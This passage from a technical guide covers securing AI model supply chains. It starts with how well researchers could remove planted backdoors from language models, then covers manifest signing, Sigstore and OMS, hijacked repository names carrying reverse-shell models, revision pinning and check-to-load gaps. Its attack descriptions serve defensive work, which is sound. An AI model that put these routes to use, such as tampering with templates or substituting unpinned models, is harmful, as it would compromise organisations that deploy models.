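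The second step removed most of the remaining backdoors. In 35 of 40 detailed runs, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time afterwards. The method also worked on most backdoors when the attacker had installed several at once. However, these attackers had not tried to make their backdoors resist the method, and the researchers still found traces of the original trigger in one cleaned model.

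Deleting part of the network gives mixed results. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of certain components, the success rate of backdoors that switched off a model's refusals fell from about 21% to between 7% and 10%. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge also fell by about a quarter. Backdoors that changed the tone of an answer appeared more often after the researchers removed 90% of the weights or components, although the model then did no better than guessing on the knowledge test.

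Researchers can measure these results because they planted the backdoors and know the triggers. An organisation that tunes an imported model has no trigger to test, so it can't tell whether it has removed a backdoor, weakened one or never had one. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved, even after someone has found the backdoor. If the model runs as an agent, the organisation can still limit the damage by withholding permissions that the task doesn't need. For example, a backdoor can't make an agent transfer money from a bank account that the agent can't access.

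## Showing that the model deployed is the model that was vetted

What a team learns in the secure development zone applies only to the files it inspected there. Production machines load their copy later, sometimes after a fresh download, so someone has to show that the files are the same. Hashes and signatures do this well, but they can't show that the files are harmless.

### Integrity, provenance and safety

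People often confuse three claims about a model:

- Integrity: the bytes have not changed since a certain moment.
- Provenance: a certain person or organisation made the files, from certain inputs and by a certain process.
- Safety: the files do no harm when someone uses them.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, separates the first two in the same way and adds claims about properties, such as a test score. The signature links each claim to the identity of whoever made it and exposes later changes, but it doesn't make the claim true. If a claim turns out to be false, the Coalition's remedy is to trust that identity less in future. This works on a company with a reputation to lose, but has little effect on an attacker who can open another account.

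A malicious model can pass signature verification. An attacker could build a pickle that opens a reverse shell and publish it in a repository signed with their own key. Verification would correctly succeed, because the files are unchanged and the holder of that key signed them.

An organisation that accepts signatures only from listed publishers would reject this one. But a listed publisher can sign something harmful without knowing it. HiddenLayer gives the example of SolarWinds, a software company whose backdoored libraries went unnoticed for months, partly because they had a valid signature. Similarly, a developer who unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data would sign the resulting backdoored model.

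### One signature for a folder of files

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. If a file has the same hash today as on the day of approval, it is the same file.

A model repository contains many files, and separate signatures would let someone combine files from different releases. The Coalition recommends one signature over a manifest, which is a list of all the files with their hashes. For a small repository it might look like this, with invented hashes:

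| File | Start of its hash |
|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | `9c41…` |
| `config.json` | `e07b…` |
| `chat_template.jinja` | `51d8…` |
| `modeling_custom.py` | `b36f…` |

Signing and verification then take four steps:

1. The publisher hashes every file and writes the manifest in a fixed layout, so that the same files always give the same manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key and stores the signature in a separate file.
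3. The user checks the signature with the matching public key and confirms that it belongs to an accepted publisher.
4. The user hashes the files on disk and compares each result with the manifest.

If an attacker adds a hidden instruction to the template, the template's hash no longer matches in step 4. If the attacker also changes the manifest to match, the signature fails in step 3. The publisher can also hash the manifest to get a single root hash for the whole model, which is convenient to write in an approval record.

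The signature protects only the files listed in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only the weights, which lets an attacker edit the templates and metadata. Signing the whole release and verifying it at inference time prevents the paper's attack. The verifier should also reject any file not listed in the manifest, since an unlisted Python file could contain custom code.

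### Signing with an identity

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) develops a free tool for signing models this way. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable release on 4 April 2025. In June the project published its signature format as a specification, OMS. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the format works with models of any size or file format, and with ordinary keys, certificates or Sigstore.

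With an ordinary key, the publisher has to keep the private half secret for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, replaces the long-lived key with a login. Trail of Bits' *We sign code now* (2022) and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describe the procedure:

1. The signing tool creates a temporary pair of keys.
2. The signer logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token confirming who they are. An automated training process can use an identity of its own.
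3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that links the temporary public key to that identity. The certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model.
4. The tool signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in a public log.
5. A user later specifies the identity and provider they expect. The tool checks both, along with the log record and the file hashes. This works even after the certificate has expired.

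The weak point is the publisher's login because, according to Sigstore's *Security model*, Fulcio accepts a valid token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof of identity. An attacker who takes over the login can therefore produce valid signatures. The log doesn't prevent this, but it records the signatures publicly, so the real publisher can notice them if somebody is monitoring the log.

NVIDIA, the most prominent adopter, has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, as NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports. Users verify them with a certificate from the company. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so the signature can't reveal tampering that happened between training and signing. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore under a company email address, but IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. Sigstore's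 *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) also classes the tool's October 2025 release as alpha software, despite its version number.

After vetting a model, an organisation can write its own manifest, sign it with its own key and configure production machines to accept only that signature, without waiting for publishers to sign their models. This signature is better evidence that the deployed model is the vetted one than the publisher's signature, which would be just as valid on a model the organisation had never examined.

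### Names that can change their contents

The publisher and repository names don't guarantee which files a program will receive. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can re-register its name and recreate its models.

The researchers looked for deleted publishers whose models were still available in Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. For each platform, they registered the name of one deleted publisher and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When they deployed the models through the platforms, they gained access to the environments running them. On Vertex AI, that environment was a container with limited access. Since the researchers reported this in February 2025, Google has searched daily for models whose publishers no longer exist and blocked the deployment of those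 models.

If a publisher transfers a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If the publisher then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, requests for the old name go to the attacker's model instead. Users may have no warning, because service isn't interrupted.

The usual protection is to pin the model to one revision by its commit identifier. The identifier is a hash that depends on every file in the repository at that revision, including the template, configuration and custom code. A branch such as "main" or a tag such as "v1.0.0" isn't enough, because the publisher can point it to different files. Pinning would also have kept out the templates that Mir2k made malicious after publication.

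Few projects do this. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel examined 1,668 public GitHub repositories that use Hugging Face's libraries. They rated two as safe, 48 as partially safe and 1,618 (97%) as unsafe because of missing pins. A missing pin is a risky setting rather than an attack, and it matters less in a demonstration than in a company's payment system. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classes it as a defect in its own right, because the program's behaviour can change without any change to its source code.

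A pin covers only one repository, so if the configuration refers to custom code in a second repository, that repository needs its own pin. Pinning also can't detect that the publisher uploaded the wrong files in the first place. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports this problem in Pythia-2.8B, a language model with versions saved at many stages of training. A widely copied revision labelled as the standard model contained the weights of a different variant. The researchers found the error by comparing hashes between versions that should have differed. Verifying each download against its own listed hash would not have caught it.

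### The gap between checking and using

Even a correct check is useful only if the model doesn't change before it is loaded. The Coalition advises verifying the model immediately after download and again just before loading it from disk. The Diffusers race showed that an attacker needs very little time between a check and a load.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines this gap in KServe, a platform that runs models on clusters of servers. Many clusters check and approve a program before it starts. But in KServe's common arrangement, the model is downloaded after that approval, so the check doesn't cover the model's bytes. Someone who changes what the model's address points to between the approval and the download gets an unapproved model into production.

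Under Kliukovkin's proposal, the component that downloads the model would also check it, and would refuse to start the service if the hash or signature failed. A missing signature would count as a failure, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. The proposal is still under review, and Kliukovkin notes that enforcing signatures when a service downloads its model remains a manual task.

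The check can add little time if it runs during the download. In Kliukovkin's test with 140 gigabytes of data, downloading took about 37 minutes. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing afterwards added 53%, because the computer had to read everything from disk again. The test used a fairly slow disk, so the 53% figure would differ on other hardware. Repeated checks are harder to speed up because they can't run during a download. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to sign and verify the largest models at every stage.

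Two gaps remain in this design. Another program with access to the same storage could alter the files after the check, so the model's folder should be read-only for everything that shares it. An attacker could also substitute an older model, perhaps one with a known fault, that has a valid signature from the same publisher. The verifier therefore has to check that the hash matches the approved version as well as that the signer is accepted.

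### When the model in use is a converted copy

Many organisations run a quantized copy of a model, in which someone has rounded the weights to fewer bits. The original developer's signature doesn't cover this copy, because quantizing changed every weight file. The volunteer who made the copy can sign it, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest volunteer can sign a tampered copy just as easily.

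A better test would be to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories and found none that recorded everything needed for this, partly because GGUF has no standard field for how someone built the conversion program. But the source weights and calibration data were available for 148 of the repositories.

They then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories by one publisher. Using only the information on the model's page, they recreated one. On a common type of processor, they recreated seven after adding two details the publisher had left out: a compiler setting that affects rounding, and each tensor's number format.

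An approximate match isn't enough, because Liu and Tsai found that a small, targeted edit could pass their statistical comparison. An organisation can avoid relying on an approximate match by quantizing the vetted weights itself. It still has to test the quantized copy, since an attacker can prepare the original weights so that even correct quantization produces a harmful model.

### When an approval lapses

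A change to the files, the software or the use can invalidate an approval, but it doesn't always mean starting again.

| Change | Why the approval lapses | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New revision | The files differ | The whole procedure |
| New loader version | It may process the same bytes differently | The trial load and tests of behaviour |
| Scanner update that flags the file | The old verdict came from a weaker scanner | The scan, followed by a review of the new alarm |
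| Tuning or quantization | The weights differ | Hashing, signing, the trial load and tests of behaviour |
| New use, such as controlling an agent | The tests covered a different use | Tests for the new use and a review of permissions |

The 2024 guidance calls for a full evaluation when there is a new model version, but loader and scanner updates can also change the result for the same file. A revision that changes only the description page could reasonably get a shorter review if matching hashes confirm that every other file is identical.

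Comparing a model's current hash with the one recorded at approval takes little compute, so it can be used to check continuously for tampering. NSA and its partners recommend keeping the hashes in a secure vault. Otherwise, an attacker who can alter the model may be able to alter its recorded hash too. Stored models still need to be rescanned after a scanner update, even if their hashes match.

The agencies also recommend preparing for automated rollback, which restores the last version known to be good when an update causes problems. This can conflict with the rules above, because an automatic rollback would restore the older version even if a scanner update has since exposed a fault in it. The registry therefore needs to mark withdrawn versions, and the rollback system must not restore them.

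A flagged model doesn't always have to go offline at once, since most scanner alarms are false. A quick review may be enough for a model that only sorts internal documents. If the model is an agent with access to payments, suspending it during the review is safer.

### Bills of materials

A model's bill of materials lists its components, training datasets, foundation models and software dependencies, according to ralphbean in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the signing tool's GitHub page. A separate provenance record describes how the model was built, and a signature can protect both documents from later changes.

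Such a list is most useful after something has gone wrong. If researchers discover a backdoor in a popular base model, an organisation can search its records for every model tuned from it. The same search works for a vulnerable library or a poisoned dataset, if the developer listed it.

Many developers don't publish their training data, and the 2024 guidance allows for this by asking organisations to examine the list of data sources "when available". The bill can then only list the data as undisclosed or describe it in terms too vague to search. Signing that entry proves who wrote it but adds no information about the data.

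A complete list of the training data would still be hard to verify. Confirming that the listed data produced the weights would require repeating the training, which is extremely expensive for a large model and may not give identical weights. Liu and Tsai could not always reproduce even a quantized file, though quantization is far simpler than training. In practice, an organisation has to rely on the developer's account of the training data.
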